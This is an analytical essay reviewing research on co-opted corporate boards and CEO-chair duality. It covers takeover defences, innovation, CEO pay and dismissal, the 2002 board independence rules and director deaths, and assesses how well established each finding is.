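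Rahman and colleagues did not use firm fixed effects, arguing that co-option changes slowly. That reason isn't very convincing, because co-option drops whenever a new CEO arrives, and Coles and colleagues used firm fixed effects with the same measure. Without firm fixed effects, the result could reflect some lasting feature of the companies, such as being hard for outsiders to value, that makes insiders' knowledge more profitable.

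The evidence on takeover defences is harder to interpret. These provisions make it difficult to buy a company against its managers' wishes, for example by letting shareholders replace only a third of the board each year. A buyer often dismisses the CEO, so a CEO has good reason to want such defences. Miah, Hasan and Mollah summarise their 2025 study in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Using 5,585 company-years from 2012 to 2022, they found 0.8% more defences at companies with co-opted boards than at those without, and that a 1% increase in the co-opted share of the board goes with a 1.4% increase in their index of defences. It is hard to see how both figures can be right, because if defences rise that fast with co-option, the gap between the two groups should be far larger than 0.8%.

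In 2021 Lee and co-authors had found the opposite, that co-opted boards adopted fewer takeover defences. They reasoned that a CEO with a friendly board already has enough protection. When co-opted boards adopt more defences, the explanation is that they are helping the CEO. Either explanation could be true, but because the idea that co-opted boards favour the CEO can account for both results, neither result supports it much.

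### Could job security encourage innovation?

Research projects often fail or take years to pay off, and a CEO who expects to lose the job after two bad years will avoid them. *The bright side of co-opted boards* (Nguyen, Vu and Yin, 2021) draws on economic theory that contracts meant to encourage innovation should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. On this view, co-opted directors may help shareholders by being less likely to dismiss a CEO for poor results.

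An invented example shows how this could work. A CEO can choose a safe project worth $100 million to the company or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth $300 million or nothing. The risky project is worth $150 million on average, so shareholders who own many companies would prefer it. The CEO gets 2% of what the project is worth and values keeping the job at $10 million. The safe project therefore gives the CEO 10 + 2 = 12, in millions. If $q$ is the chance that the board keeps the CEO after a failure, the risky project gives the CEO on average

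$$0.5 \times (10 + 6) + 0.5 \times 10q = 8 + 5q$$

This is more than 12 only if $q$ is above 0.8. A board that dismisses the CEO after half of all failures will get the safe project, and the company will be $50 million worse off on average.

But the CEO may also have a pet project, equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing, that would bring prestige the CEO values at $3 million. It gives the CEO

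$$0.5 \times (10 + 2) + 0.5 \times 10q + 3 = 9 + 5q$$

The CEO prefers the pet project to the safe project if $q$ is above 0.6, and to the good risky project whatever $q$ is. Yet the pet project is worth only $50 million to the company on average. A patient board makes both risky projects attractive to the CEO, so an outsider who sees only that the board rarely dismisses CEOs for failure can't tell whether it is tolerant or captured. A good board would be patient about results but have directors willing to refuse the pet project at the start.

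The evidence on research spending is also inconclusive. Chintrakarn, Jiraporn and colleagues (2016), in *Do co-opted directors mitigate managerial myopia?*, found that companies with more co-option spent significantly more on research and development (R&D), and argued that managers with secure jobs are more willing to invest for the long term. Harris and co-authors replied in 2019 that spending is a poor measure because much research produces nothing. According to their abstract in East Carolina University's *Department of Finance Published Work*, co-opted directors let managers put too much money into inefficient projects, and R&D output fell.

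Nguyen and colleagues found more output, at least in patents. In their sample of 1,709 US companies from 1996 to 2009, one more co-opted director at a typical company was associated with 0.19 more patents a year, or roughly one more every five years. Citations of the company's patents, a rough sign of their importance, also increased. Both findings could be true if Harris and co-authors' "output" means output per dollar. For example, a company that spends 20% more on research and gets 5% more patents gets about 12% fewer patents per dollar. A patent count doesn't show whether the extra patents were worth the extra money to shareholders.

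The patent result also depends on which directors one counts. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect of all co-opted directors as "relatively weak and sensitive" to the choice of measure and regression, so they concentrated on co-opted independent directors, whose effect was robust. They note that earlier research found more patents at companies with more independent boards. Independence may therefore explain some of the apparent benefit of co-option.

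Another problem with the tolerance argument is that the theory calls for rewarding long-term success as well as tolerating failure. Coles and colleagues found no sign that co-opted boards tied the CEO's wealth more closely to the share price, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves found a weaker link between pay and performance where there were more co-opted independent directors. A CEO in that position is free to take risks but has no special reason to choose good ones.

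The other problem is that the dismissal estimates of Coles and colleagues don't establish that co-opted boards make CEOs' jobs more secure, although people who suspect capture usually assume this too. Anyone who attributes higher research spending to the CEO's job security therefore needs better evidence of that security.

### Many results from the same data

A scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without combining the results, identified 84 relevant articles on co-option and kept 30. Articles had to be in ranked journals and, with two exceptions, have been cited at least once by other researchers. The reviewers concluded that most of the articles suggest that co-opted boards reduce a company's value. But the count of 30 overstates the evidence, because at least five of the articles aren't about company boards. One is about local elites in Sierra Leone and another is about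 religion and politics, and they use "co-opt" in a sense closer to Selznick's older one.

Seventy per cent of the articles use US data, and the few results from elsewhere are mixed. In Australia, pension funds with more co-opted directors performed worse and charged higher fees, but companies with more co-opted directors had a lower cost of equity, meaning investors accepted a lower return on their shares. US results on risk also differ. Baghdadi and co-authors linked co-option to a higher risk of default, while Chaivisuttangkun and Jiraporn found that companies with more co-opted directors were less risky during the 2008 financial crisis.

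Even the studies that agree are not independent of one another. Zaman and colleagues took their co-option figures from the website of Lalitha Naveen, who helped create the measure, and so did Rahman and colleagues. If the measure partly reflects something else, such as whether a founder leads the company, the same error can produce misleading results for misconduct, insider trading or any other outcome. Studies that share data and a measure are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of studies with separate data and different measures.

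Free data also make selective reporting easy. Suppose researchers test 20 outcomes that have no connection with co-option, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears significant is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If journals prefer significant results, readers will see the one significant result and not the other nineteen. Researchers can also choose among methods for each outcome. Coles and colleagues offer four measures of co-option, and each can be tested with firm or industry fixed effects, which gives at least eight possible regressions. These choices can affect which results readers see even if nobody cheats. The investment result depends on firm fixed effects, the insider-trading researchers avoid them, and both teams gave a reason for their main choice.

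No one knows how much selective reporting has affected this literature. Some researchers have been open about weak results. Nguyen and colleagues said their broader measure was fragile, and Coles and colleagues reported their insignificant estimates along with the others. A study that ran the same regressions on all these outcomes and published every result would help.

Selective reporting is less likely to explain the whole pattern in accounts, penalties and clawbacks. Zaman et al. and Huang et al. both began with two opposing predictions, since concern for their reputations might make even co-opted directors stricter. A finding that co-opted boards were stricter would have been surprising and probably easy to publish, but a finding of no difference might have gone unpublished. The published effects are therefore probably too large on average, but their direction is unlikely to be wrong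 in all three areas.

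## Is the appointment itself the cause?

A company may have a highly co-opted board and a well-paid CEO even if the board did not cause the high pay. An excellent CEO will probably stay long enough for most of the directors to be replaced, and will also command a high salary. This is the problem of endogeneity, in which a board's make-up and the company's outcomes may share a cause, or the outcomes may change the board.

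Adams and colleagues illustrate the danger with two companies that have boards of different sizes, and the same reasoning applies to co-option. Suppose company A is worth 100 at its best level of co-option, 0.3. Company B has a harder business and is worth 80 at its own best level, 0.7. Each loses 100 times the square of the distance if it moves away from that level. Anyone comparing the two will see that the more co-opted company is worth 20 less, and may advise B to copy A. B would then be worth

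$$80 - 100 \times (0.7 - 0.3)^2 = 64$$

Firm fixed effects remove whatever stays the same about a company, but not what changes from one CEO or year to the next.

### Four other explanations

CEOs may gain power over time in other ways, for instance by learning more about the business than any director knows. When Coles and colleagues used CEO tenure in place of co-option, they found a similar result for dismissals but not for pay or investment. Time in office may well explain the dismissal result, then, but is unlikely to explain the higher pay. Longer-serving CEOs also had more of their wealth tied to the share price, not less. Even for pay, though, a linear control for tenure could miss power that grows quickly at first and then levels off.

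The CEO's ability is harder to rule out, and the tests by Coles and colleagues don't do so, because they had no measure of it. Their pay regressions control for the company's share return and profits, so the result isn't just a reward for a good year, but a board's opinion of its CEO depends on much more. Firm fixed effects don't help much, since the same company may have a brilliant CEO for twelve years and a mediocre one for three. The main evidence against this explanation is still the finding by Core and colleagues that companies did worse after paying their CEOs more than expected. Some evidence supports it, since Coles and colleagues mention a preliminary result, left out of their tables, that market value relative to assets rose with co-option at companies that depend heavily on research or face unusual risks of their own.

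Co-opted directors are also newer on average, and may be slow to react to bad results because they are still learning. The evidence against this explanation is more convincing. Controlling for directors' average length of service made little difference to the results for pay or the other outcomes. Removing the part of co-option that average service explains also made little difference. On its own, average service was related only to pay.

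The linear control for tenure leaves a gap in these tests. *Zombie Board*, a study of directors' tenure, found that company value and the quality of decisions rise with the board's average tenure up to a point and then fall. If boards averaging two and eighteen years perform equally poorly and those averaging ten perform well, a straight line fitted to the data will be flat, and the control will miss the effect of inexperience.

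Finally, companies in trouble change their boards. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) found that after independent directors left unexpectedly, companies performed worse, made worse acquisitions, and were more likely to correct their accounts and face shareholder lawsuits. Some of these directors probably saw trouble coming. Suppose two longer-serving directors leave a ten-member board for this reason and two new ones replace them. Co-option rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and a year later the company admits that its accounts were wrong. The rise in co-option seems to have predicted the misstatement, but the hidden problem caused both.

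Controlling for the previous year's returns won't establish whether the appointment itself is the cause, because directors may know about a problem before the share price reflects it. Coles and colleagues needed a rise in co-option that was unrelated to the company's performance.

### The 2002 rules as a natural experiment

Coles and colleagues used the exchange rules proposed in 2002, which required companies to have a majority of independent directors. Earlier research they cite found that companies without a majority got one by adding new independent directors. These directors were co-opted by definition because they joined under the sitting CEO. In the simplest case, if a board of ten with four independent directors and four co-opted ones adds three independent directors, seven of thirteen are independent and seven of thirteen are co-opted, so both shares rise from 0.40 to 0.54.

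Researchers usually study such a change with difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the affected companies with the change at the others, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. But a plain comparison of pay would not isolate co-option, because around the same time the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened financial reporting, the exchanges required independent committees, and the press watched companies more closely.

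Coles and colleagues therefore compared slopes instead of levels of pay. The slope is the amount by which the logarithm of pay rises as co-option goes from 0 to 1. They let it differ between the two groups of companies and between the periods before and after the reforms:

$$\ln(\text{Pay}) = \beta_1 C + \beta_2 (P \times C) + \beta_3 (N \times C) + \beta_4 (P \times N \times C) + \ldots$$

Here $C$ is co-option, $P$ is 1 from 2002 onward and 0 before, and $N$ is 1 for companies that lacked an independent majority in 2001 and 0 for the rest. The other terms are controls. Adding the coefficients that apply to each group gives four slopes. The table also shows what Coles and colleagues assume each slope contains: the true ("clean") effect of co-option, a bias from endogeneity, and any change that the reforms made to the slope by other routes.

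| | 1996–2001 | 2002–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent majority in 2001** | $\beta_1$ = clean + bias | $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ = clean + bias + reforms |
| **No independent majority in 2001** | $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ = clean + own bias | $\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3 + \beta_4$ = clean + reforms |

The bottom right cell contains no bias, on the reasoning that the rules forced co-option up at these companies. It still contains the effect of the reforms. In the top row, the only difference between the two periods is the reforms, so that effect equals $\beta_2$. Subtracting it from the bottom right cell leaves the clean effect:

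$$(\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3 + \beta_4) - \beta_2 = \beta_1 + \beta_3 + \beta_4$$

For example, suppose the slopes are 0.40 and 0.35 in the top row, and 0.50 and 0.25 in the bottom row. The reforms lowered the slope by 0.05 at companies that already had an independent majority. Without the reforms, the 0.25 would have been 0.30, which is the clean effect. (The coefficient $\beta_4$, which a standard study would report, is −0.20 here. Under these assumptions, it measures only the bias that the rules removed.)

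The table below shows the results next to the ordinary estimates. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value of about 2 or more is significant at the usual 5% level. For dismissals, a positive figure means a weaker link between returns and forced exits.

| Outcome | Ordinary estimate | Clean estimate | t-statistic of clean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals (co-option × returns) | 2.00 | 8.92 | 1.7 |
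| Logarithm of CEO pay | 0.23 | 0.84 | 3.3 |
| Pay-performance sensitivity | −$285,000 | +$836,000 | 1.2 |
| Investment as a share of assets | 0.006 | 0.010 | 1.0 |

Only the pay estimate is clearly significant. The dismissal estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the other two could easily be noise. Coles and colleagues conclude that the experiment broadly supports their main results, with weaker evidence on investment.

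### A pay estimate that is too large

A coefficient of 0.84 means that going from no co-option to full co-option multiplies pay by $e^{0.84}$, or about 2.3. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option would raise pay by about 31%, or roughly $1.5 million a year at average pay, compared with 7% in the ordinary estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 1.34, so even its lower end is above the ordinary estimate of 0.23.

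The clean estimate is nearly four times as large as the ordinary one, but under most of the rival explanations it should be smaller. If able or entrenched CEOs have both co-opted boards and high pay, for example, the ordinary estimate should be too high. Taken at face value, the larger estimate means that hidden factors greatly reduce pay at companies with co-opted boards. That is possible, since founders tend to have heavily co-opted boards and some take only a token salary. But it is at least as likely that something is wrong with the method.

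One weak point is the assumption that the bias disappeared at companies without an independent majority. The rules explain only some of the changes in those companies' co-option between 2002 and 2010. Directors also retired, and CEOs changed for the usual reasons. If a company changed its CEO in 2006, the directors it had added because of the rules stopped counting as co-opted. The regression uses all of these changes, not just the ones the rules forced. Companies also had until 2004 or 2005 to comply, so for the first two years or more of the "after" period, many did not yet have to comply.

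The method also assumes that the reforms changed the slope equally in both groups. If either assumption fails, the figure that Coles and colleagues call clean is really

$$\text{clean effect} + \text{remaining bias} + (\text{reform effect}_N - \text{reform effect}_M)$$

where $N$ stands for companies without an independent majority in 2001 and $M$ for those with one. In the example above, if the reforms had raised the slope by an extra 0.20 at the first group, the method would report a clean effect of 0.50 instead of 0.30.

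The reforms almost certainly affected the groups differently. In *Board Structure and Monitoring*, Guo and Masulis (2015) studied the same rules at 1,231 companies. Of the companies without an independent majority in 2001, 95% also lacked a fully independent nominating committee. Guo and Masulis's figures imply that about 60% of the others lacked one. So the companies that had to add directors were also more likely to have to reduce the CEO's role in choosing them.

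Directors who joined in this way may owe the CEO less than earlier co-opted directors did, even though both groups count as co-opted by joining date. This can't explain the high pay estimate, because less beholden directors should make the effect smaller. But the experiment tests an unusual kind of co-option, so its result might not apply to a director whom the CEO proposed in 1998.

Coles and colleagues also present the experiment as an alternative to firm fixed effects, and they mention only year effects when describing it. Its results may therefore reflect lasting differences between companies, which the ordinary estimates remove.

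The dismissal estimate of 8.92 has a separate problem. It would mean that fully co-opted boards force out their CEOs after good years, unless the coefficient on returns, about −2.2 in the ordinary regression, was roughly four times as large in the experiment. Coles and colleagues didn't report that coefficient for the experiment, so readers can't check.

### Other studies of the same rules

Guo and Masulis found that the companies that had to add directors became less lenient toward their CEOs, although one might expect the reverse if co-option weakens boards. Before the rules, at companies without an independent majority, a fall in share returns from 23 points above the market to 20 points below it raised the chance that the CEO would be forced out by 1.5 percentage points. After the rules, that increase grew by 2.4 points relative to other companies.

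This doesn't strictly contradict Coles and colleagues, who tried to separate the effect of co-option from the other effects of the reforms. The benefits of independence may have outweighed the harm from co-option. But if co-option does as much harm as the figure of 8.92 suggests, those benefits must have been very large.

The study by Guo and Masulis is also better designed. They compared companies in the same industry that had been about equally likely to lack an independent majority, and they kept firm fixed effects. They started the "after" period in 2005, when companies had to comply. They used news reports as well as age to identify forced exits, and left out CEOs who lost their jobs over legal or ethical violations. The rules on audit and pay committees had no significant effect on dismissals. This makes it less likely that companies with weak boards were simply catching up with the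 rest, because catching up would probably have produced the same pattern there too.

Their most relevant result for co-option comes from companies that already had a majority of independent directors but had to make their nominating committee fully independent. CEO dismissals at these companies also became more responsive to performance, especially where the CEO had sat on the committee. Coles and colleagues had found no link between dismissals and the CEO's formal involvement in choosing directors, but they were not studying a forced change in that involvement. The result from the forced change is fairly good evidence that a CEO's influence over appointments weakens monitoring, but it doesn't show that the new directors made the difference. Directors already on the board may have become bolder because the CEO could no longer easily block their renomination.

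The same rules have already led to one false result about pay. Chhaochharia and Grinstein had estimated that CEO pay fell 17% more at companies that had to add independent directors than at those that didn't. *CEO Compensation and Board Structure Revisited* (Guthrie, Sokolowsky and Wan, 2012) traced 74% of that difference to two of the 865 companies, where the pay cuts had little to do with a stricter board. One was Apple, where Steve Jobs's pay fell from about $600 million in 2000, mostly in options that later proved worthless, to $1 a year. The other was Fossil, a watch company, whose CEO owned about 30% of the shares together with his brother and had asked for his pay to be cut to almost nothing.

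Without those two companies, Guthrie and colleagues found no significant effect of the majority rule on pay. On the invented board above, where co-option rose by 0.14, the clean estimate of Coles and colleagues would predict about 12% more pay. Nothing like that is visible in the overall figures, although other parts of the reforms could have offset it. (Coles and colleagues capped extreme values, which gives them some protection against cases like Apple.)

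Guthrie and colleagues found that CEO pay rose at companies that had to make their pay committees fully independent. New directors who were independent only on paper could explain this. But the rise was largest where big shareholders were watching closely, where one would least expect the CEO to control the committee. Guo and Masulis suggest another explanation, that CEOs who face stricter boards want more pay because their jobs are less secure.

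In *The Trouble with Instruments*, Atanasov and Black (2021) re-examined three of the apparently strongest papers that used outside shocks to measure causal effects, including one on outside directors. When they compared only companies that had been similar beforehand, the method no longer worked in any of the three. The affected and unaffected companies had also been following different trends before the shock. They found the same faults in other papers based on the same shocks.

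Those papers used a somewhat different technique from the difference-in-differences used by Coles and colleagues, but Atanasov and Black say that much of their advice applies to both. The similarity of the two groups matters here because Guo and Masulis found that companies without an independent majority on the board were smaller, had more room to grow and had more volatile share prices. Coles and colleagues controlled for many company characteristics but did not match the groups.

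Evidence from abroad doesn't show whether the appointment itself is the cause. Guo and Masulis cite a 2002 study which found that CEO departures became more sensitive to performance at British companies after they adopted the Cadbury Commission's recommendations on boards. But companies could decline to follow the recommendations if they explained why, so those that adopted them may already have wanted stricter boards. The study also concerns the number of outside directors, not when they joined.

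### What happens when a director dies

A sudden death removes a director for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, which makes it a better test than a resignation. In *The value of independent directors*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) examined sudden deaths of US directors from 1994 to 2007. According to an earlier draft with the same title (Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen, 2008), they searched for all director deaths and kept heart attacks, strokes, accidents and other deaths described as sudden. They left out deaths from cancer, suicide and complications of surgery or long illness, which investors might have anticipated.

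The final sample had 229 sudden deaths, 108 of them of independent directors. According to a 2011 summary by HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, share prices fell by an average of 0.85% when an independent director died, or about $35 million at a typical company in the sample. The price change was 1.8 percentage points higher if the director had joined under the current CEO. If half of the independent directors had done so, prices would have fallen by about 1.75% on average after the deaths of directors who joined before the CEO took office, and barely changed after the deaths of the others.

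The reaction was also milder for directors who had served longer, by 0.16 points for each year. Since co-opted directors have usually served for less time, tenure can't explain why investors missed them less. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*, the difference remains after controlling for the director's tenure.

The timing of these deaths was random, but which directors had joined under the current CEO was not. CEOs may pick less capable people, or companies with long-serving CEOs may need their directors less. Nguyen and Nielsen dealt with ability more directly when they measured the value of independence, using 30 people who were independent on some boards but not on others. They found that share prices fell by about 5% when such a person died, after allowing for the person's qualities. It would be very useful to make the same comparison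 between boards where a person was co-opted and boards where that person wasn't.

Any director who joins the board under the current CEO is co-opted, including one who replaces a director who has died. A co-opted director's death therefore leaves the board's make-up unchanged, but the company can't replace a director who predates the CEO with another non-co-opted director until the CEO changes. The larger fall in the share price after these deaths may partly reflect this loss, which would fit the idea that investors value directors who were there before the CEO.

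A study could follow both groups of companies for several years to see whether pay and dismissals change more after the death of a longer-serving director, but with a hundred or so cases it would probably not detect the difference in pay. A single seat on a board of ten changes co-option by only 0.1, which implies about 2% more pay under the ordinary estimate.

### How well established is each claim?

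In the table below, "correlation" means the link appears in the data but an important rival explanation remains. "Suggestive" means some evidence also counts against the main rival explanations. "Well identified" means the comparison uses events that are very unlikely to share a cause with the outcome.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investors value independent directors | Well identified | Share prices fall when one dies suddenly |
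| The rules on board and nominating committee independence tied dismissals more closely to performance | Suggestive, close to well identified | Matched companies and no effect from the other committee rules, but compliance before the rules was not random |
| Investors value co-opted independent directors less | Suggestive | The deaths were random, but who had joined under the CEO was not |
| Co-opted boards pay CEOs more | Suggestive | CEO tenure and directors' inexperience don't explain it, but CEO ability might |
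| Appointment ties make fraud more likely | Suggestive | The result also held when Khanna and colleagues used deaths and remote headquarters as sources of variation |
| Forced exits follow returns less closely under co-opted boards | Correlation | CEO tenure gives a similar result |
| Co-opted boards invest more | Correlation | The link disappears in comparisons within industries, and the experiment found nothing clear |
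| Co-opted boards have more misstatements and penalties and are slower to adopt clawbacks | Correlation | Companies in trouble may change their boards first |
| Co-opted boards tie the CEO's wealth less closely to the share price | Weak correlation | The ordinary estimate is not quite significant, and its sign reverses in the experiment |

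## Does it matter if the CEO also chairs the board?

The evidence on co-option concerns who sits on a board, not who chairs it. At about two in five of the largest US companies, the CEO is also the chair, which researchers call CEO duality. Even directors who owe the CEO nothing may struggle to judge the CEO if the CEO decides what they discuss.

### What the chair controls

The chair calls board meetings, sets the agenda, has a large say in which papers directors get beforehand, and runs the discussion. The economist Michael Jensen thought the chair should also "oversee the process of hiring, firing, evaluating, and compensating the CEO" (quoted in Brickley, Coles and Jarrell, 1997, *Leadership structure*).

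The chair's powers matter most when something is going wrong. Suppose two directors doubt that an acquisition is working. An independent chair can put it at the top of the agenda, ask the finance chief for the figures and have the directors discuss them without the CEO in the room. A CEO who chairs the board can, without lying or breaking a rule, put it last, after a long budget presentation, when directors are already leaving.

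Duality doesn't affect the co-option figure, so the invented board of ten has co-option of 0.5 whether or not its CEO chairs it. A CEO who gets both jobs on the first day has no co-opted directors yet. After fifteen years, a CEO may sit under an independent chair on a board where everyone, including the chair, is co-opted. But duality and co-option often go together, because both become more likely the longer a CEO stays. The chair may also influence who joins the board. Jensen wanted independent chairs to have the right to propose new directors, which would take some of that influence from the CEO.

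### Who holds the chair

Boards that combine the roles usually appoint a lead independent director as a counterweight. According to *CEO/Chair Leadership* (Marchis-Mouren, 2026), a report for the business research group The Conference Board, the lead director usually runs the sessions that independent directors hold without management, acts as a go-between with the CEO, comments on agendas and meeting dates, and talks to shareholders when necessary. How much this restrains a CEO depends on the lead director's exact powers. For example, a lead director who can veto the agenda has much more of a chair's power than one who can only comment on it.

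In February 2010, SEC rules began requiring US companies to explain why they combine or separate the chair and CEO roles, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Separation of Chair and CEO Roles* (2011). Marchis-Mouren reports that 64% of the S&P 500 companies that combined the roles and gave a reason in 2025 mentioned a lead director.

In another common arrangement, the former CEO stays on as chair while a successor settles in. About half of US CEO changes since 2020 have worked this way, with the former CEO typically staying as chair for just over two years. Former CEOs can tell when their successors' explanations don't make sense, but they may also defend their own past decisions, and they probably helped choose the successor. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, points out that Enron had a separate chair and CEO in the months before it collapsed.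 The chair, Kenneth Lay, had been CEO before Jeffrey Skilling took over that job.

Even an independent chair may see the job as supporting the CEO. *Being the CEO's boss* (Krause, 2016) quotes a description of the chair's role, which is to "help the board be productive, help the CEO be successful". Researchers had mostly assumed that companies separate the two roles to get more control over the CEO, but a chair who sees the job this way may not provide much control.

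### The case for each arrangement

People who want to separate the roles argue that nobody should run the body that judges them. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that large organisations need to separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve them and check the results, a job that falls at the highest level to the board. Benjamin Rosen, who chaired the computer maker Compaq when it fired its CEO in 1991, told Congress that a CEO who is also chair gives management "de facto control".

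Brickley and colleagues reply that an outside chair needs supervision too. Such a chair could seek personal advantage from the power to set agendas and remove the CEO, or could fail to work very hard. Usually nobody on the board has more money and reputation at stake in the company than the CEO. The CEO also knows things about the business that an outsider will never fully learn. With two leaders, people inside and outside the company may be unsure who is in charge, and shareholders may not know whom to blame for bad results. A separate chair also costs money, though not much for a large company. General Motors paid its outside chair $300,000 in 1993.

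A CEO who doesn't chair the board normally still sits on it and can tell the other directors what they need to know, which weakens the argument about knowledge. Confusion over who is in charge is a more serious risk, but a board can reduce it by writing down who decides what.

Brickley and colleagues also argue that the chair is a useful reward. Many boards give it to a new CEO who has done well, and a ban on combining the roles would remove that incentive. CEOs must want the title partly for prestige. But if they also want it because a CEO who chairs the board is supervised less closely, the reward is the same concession that Hermalin and Weisbach describe in their bargaining model, and it harms shareholders in the same way.

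### Passing the baton

This custom of promoting successful CEOs to chair complicates comparisons between companies that combine the roles and those that separate them. Brickley and colleagues examined 661 large US companies at the end of 1988. The CEO was chair at 81% of them, 14% had a separate chair and 5% had no chair. Of the 93 separate chairs, 76 were founders or former executives of the company or an affiliate. Only 17 companies (2.6%) had an independent chair, and many of those were special cases, for instance because the chair or the chair's family owned a large stake.

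They then followed 50 CEOs who had been in the job for less than three years and were not yet chair. Within five years, 24 had become chair and seven had left both the job and the board. Most of the others had lost their company in a takeover, stayed CEO without becoming chair, or given up the CEO's job but kept a board seat. During the trial period, the median share return was 5.4% a year under the CEOs who became chair and −28.4% a year under those who left. Richard Vancil described this kind of succession in 1987 and called it "passing the baton".

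In 1993, for example, the American Express board removed James Robinson as CEO and chair. It made Harvey Golub CEO and an outside director chair, and set up a committee to watch Golub. Five months later it dissolved the committee and made Golub chair as well.

Many CEOs who hold both titles have already proved themselves to their boards, while boards are still evaluating many of the others. Companies that combine the roles would therefore look better on average even if combining them had no effect. In *The influence of learning and bargaining on CEO-chair duality* (2021), Jayaraman, Nanda and Ryan follow Hermalin and Weisbach in treating a board's structure as something companies arrive at for their own reasons. They cite a review by Krause and co-authors, who found no consensus that duality either helps or harms companies and advised against forcing them to separate the roles.

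### Do companies with combined roles do worse?

Brickley and colleagues compared companies that combined the CEO and chair roles with companies that separated them. They used eight measures of profitability and share returns, and allowed for company size, CEO tenure and whether the company was in finance. Companies with combined roles did better on seven measures, significantly so on three. Because successful CEOs are given the title of chair, this is poor evidence that combining the roles improves performance. It does count against the claim, common at the time, that companies with combined roles plainly did worse.

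They also measured how share prices reacted when 102 companies announced they were splitting the roles and 162 announced they were combining them, between 1984 and 1991. Neither kind of announcement produced a significant reaction on average. When they left out announcements that coincided with other company news, share prices fell by 0.7% after a split, but this was significant on only one of three statistical tests. In 76 of the 102 splits, the CEO kept the chair and handed the CEO's job to a successor. Investors had probably expected this. Only five of the splits took the chair from a CEO who stayed in the job, which is what campaigners usually ask for.

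Dey, Engel and Liu (2011), in *CEO and board chair roles*, studied companies that split the roles under pressure from investors. These companies' share prices reacted worse to the announcement, they performed worse afterwards, and their investments added less to shareholder wealth. According to a 2012 summary, reposted on a blog as *To split CEO or not to . In M&A game* (2023), their return on assets was 1.8% below that of companies that split without pressure and 3.4% below that of a control group. The results were worst at the companies whose characteristics made combined roles most likely.

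This fits the view that combined roles suit some companies, and that outsiders who force a change can do harm. In an Indiana University press release, *CEO and chair roles shouldn't be split* (2012), Krause warns that boards that split the roles under the wrong conditions "can send their company off a cliff". But investors pressure companies they are unhappy with, and many of those companies might have kept declining whoever chaired the board. A board that gives in reluctantly may also pick a chair who won't challenge the CEO.

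Yang and Zhao (2014), in *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, used an event that no company controlled, the free trade agreement between Canada and the United States that took effect in January 1989. What appears to be an earlier draft, *When Does CEO Duality Add Value?*, followed 424 large US companies from 1984 to 1993 and estimated

$$Q = \gamma_1 (\text{Tariff} \times \text{Post} \times \text{Duality}) + \ldots$$

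$Q$ is Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Tariff is the average US tariff on Canadian goods in the company's industry before the agreement, so it measures how much protection the industry was about to lose. Post is 1 from 1989 onward, and Duality is 1 if the CEO was also chair in 1988. A positive $\gamma_1$ means that companies with combined roles gained value relative to the others, and more so in industries that lost more protection. The relative gain was 6.0%, or 12.2% excluding industries that had no tariff to lose.

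The draft goes too far in presenting this as proof that duality raises a company's value when competition increases. The agreement changed competition from outside, but companies did not choose at random which CEOs would also chair the board. CEOs who had earned the title through good results may have been better at handling new competitors. A 6% gain also seems large for the removal of tariffs that averaged 1.1%.

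A better experiment would change who holds the chair. Britain came close to one in 1992, when the Cadbury Committee's code urged companies to separate the roles of CEO and chair. The same draft cites a study of 1,124 British industrial companies from 1989 to 1996, which found that performance did not improve after companies separated them.

Pooling the studies hasn't done much to settle the question. A 1998 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 31 studies, found no effect of duality on performance. Yu's 2023 review of 314 studies, *CEO Duality and Firm Performance*, attributes their conflicting results to differences in performance measures, research designs, samples and ways of handling endogeneity. The most recent meta-analysis is *A Process Model of Board Characteristics and Firm Financial Performance*, by Hasija, Zaandam and colleagues (2026). It examines the steps between board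 characteristics and financial performance, because several earlier meta-analyses had failed to establish a systematic link between the two. The 2022 conference version, *Opening The Black Box Between Board Characteristics And Firm Performance*, drew on 139 studies.

It seems sensible to study particular decisions rather than profits, because many things affect profits and a chair can affect them only through such decisions. For example, Gontarek and Belghitar (2020), in *CEO chairman controversy*, found that banks whose CEO was also chair took more risk. The decision that matters most for monitoring is whether to dismiss the CEO.

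### Are CEOs who chair the board harder to dismiss?

Goyal and Park (2002), in *Board leadership structure and CEO turnover*, found that CEO departures were less sensitive to performance where the CEO also chaired the board. They concluded that boards without an independent leader find it difficult to remove CEOs who perform badly.

Coles and colleagues included duality in their dismissal regressions and got a different result. CEOs who were also chair had far fewer forced exits. The coefficient was −1.148, and since

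$$e^{-1.148} \approx 0.32$$

their odds of a forced exit were about a third of those of other CEOs. But the product of duality and share returns, which would show whether duality weakens the link between results and dismissal, was only 0.100 and nowhere near significant. With tenure-weighted co-option it was −0.449, also not significant.

Studies may disagree partly because some measure sensitivity in relative terms, as Coles and colleagues do, and others in percentage points. Suppose a bad year raises the chance of a forced exit from 3% to 6% for a CEO who isn't chair. If a CEO who is chair has a third of those odds, the chance rises from about 1% to 2%. Both chances double, but the first rises by three points and the second by one, so a study that measured points would report that duality protects CEOs from bad results.

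This can't be the whole explanation. Graham and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, using data from 1960 onward. They found that departures were significantly less sensitive to both profits and share returns when the CEO also chaired the board. The results were similar whether they modeled departures in percentage points or in odds. However, they counted every departure, including ordinary retirements, which have little to do with last year's results.

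Co-option could account for some of the rest. CEOs who also chair the board have usually served longer and so have more co-opted directors. Goyal and Park wrote twelve years before Coles and colleagues published their measure of co-option, and may have attributed to duality an effect that came from co-opted directors. When Coles and colleagues tested together whether duality and co-option changed how strongly dismissal depended on returns, only co-option had a significant effect.

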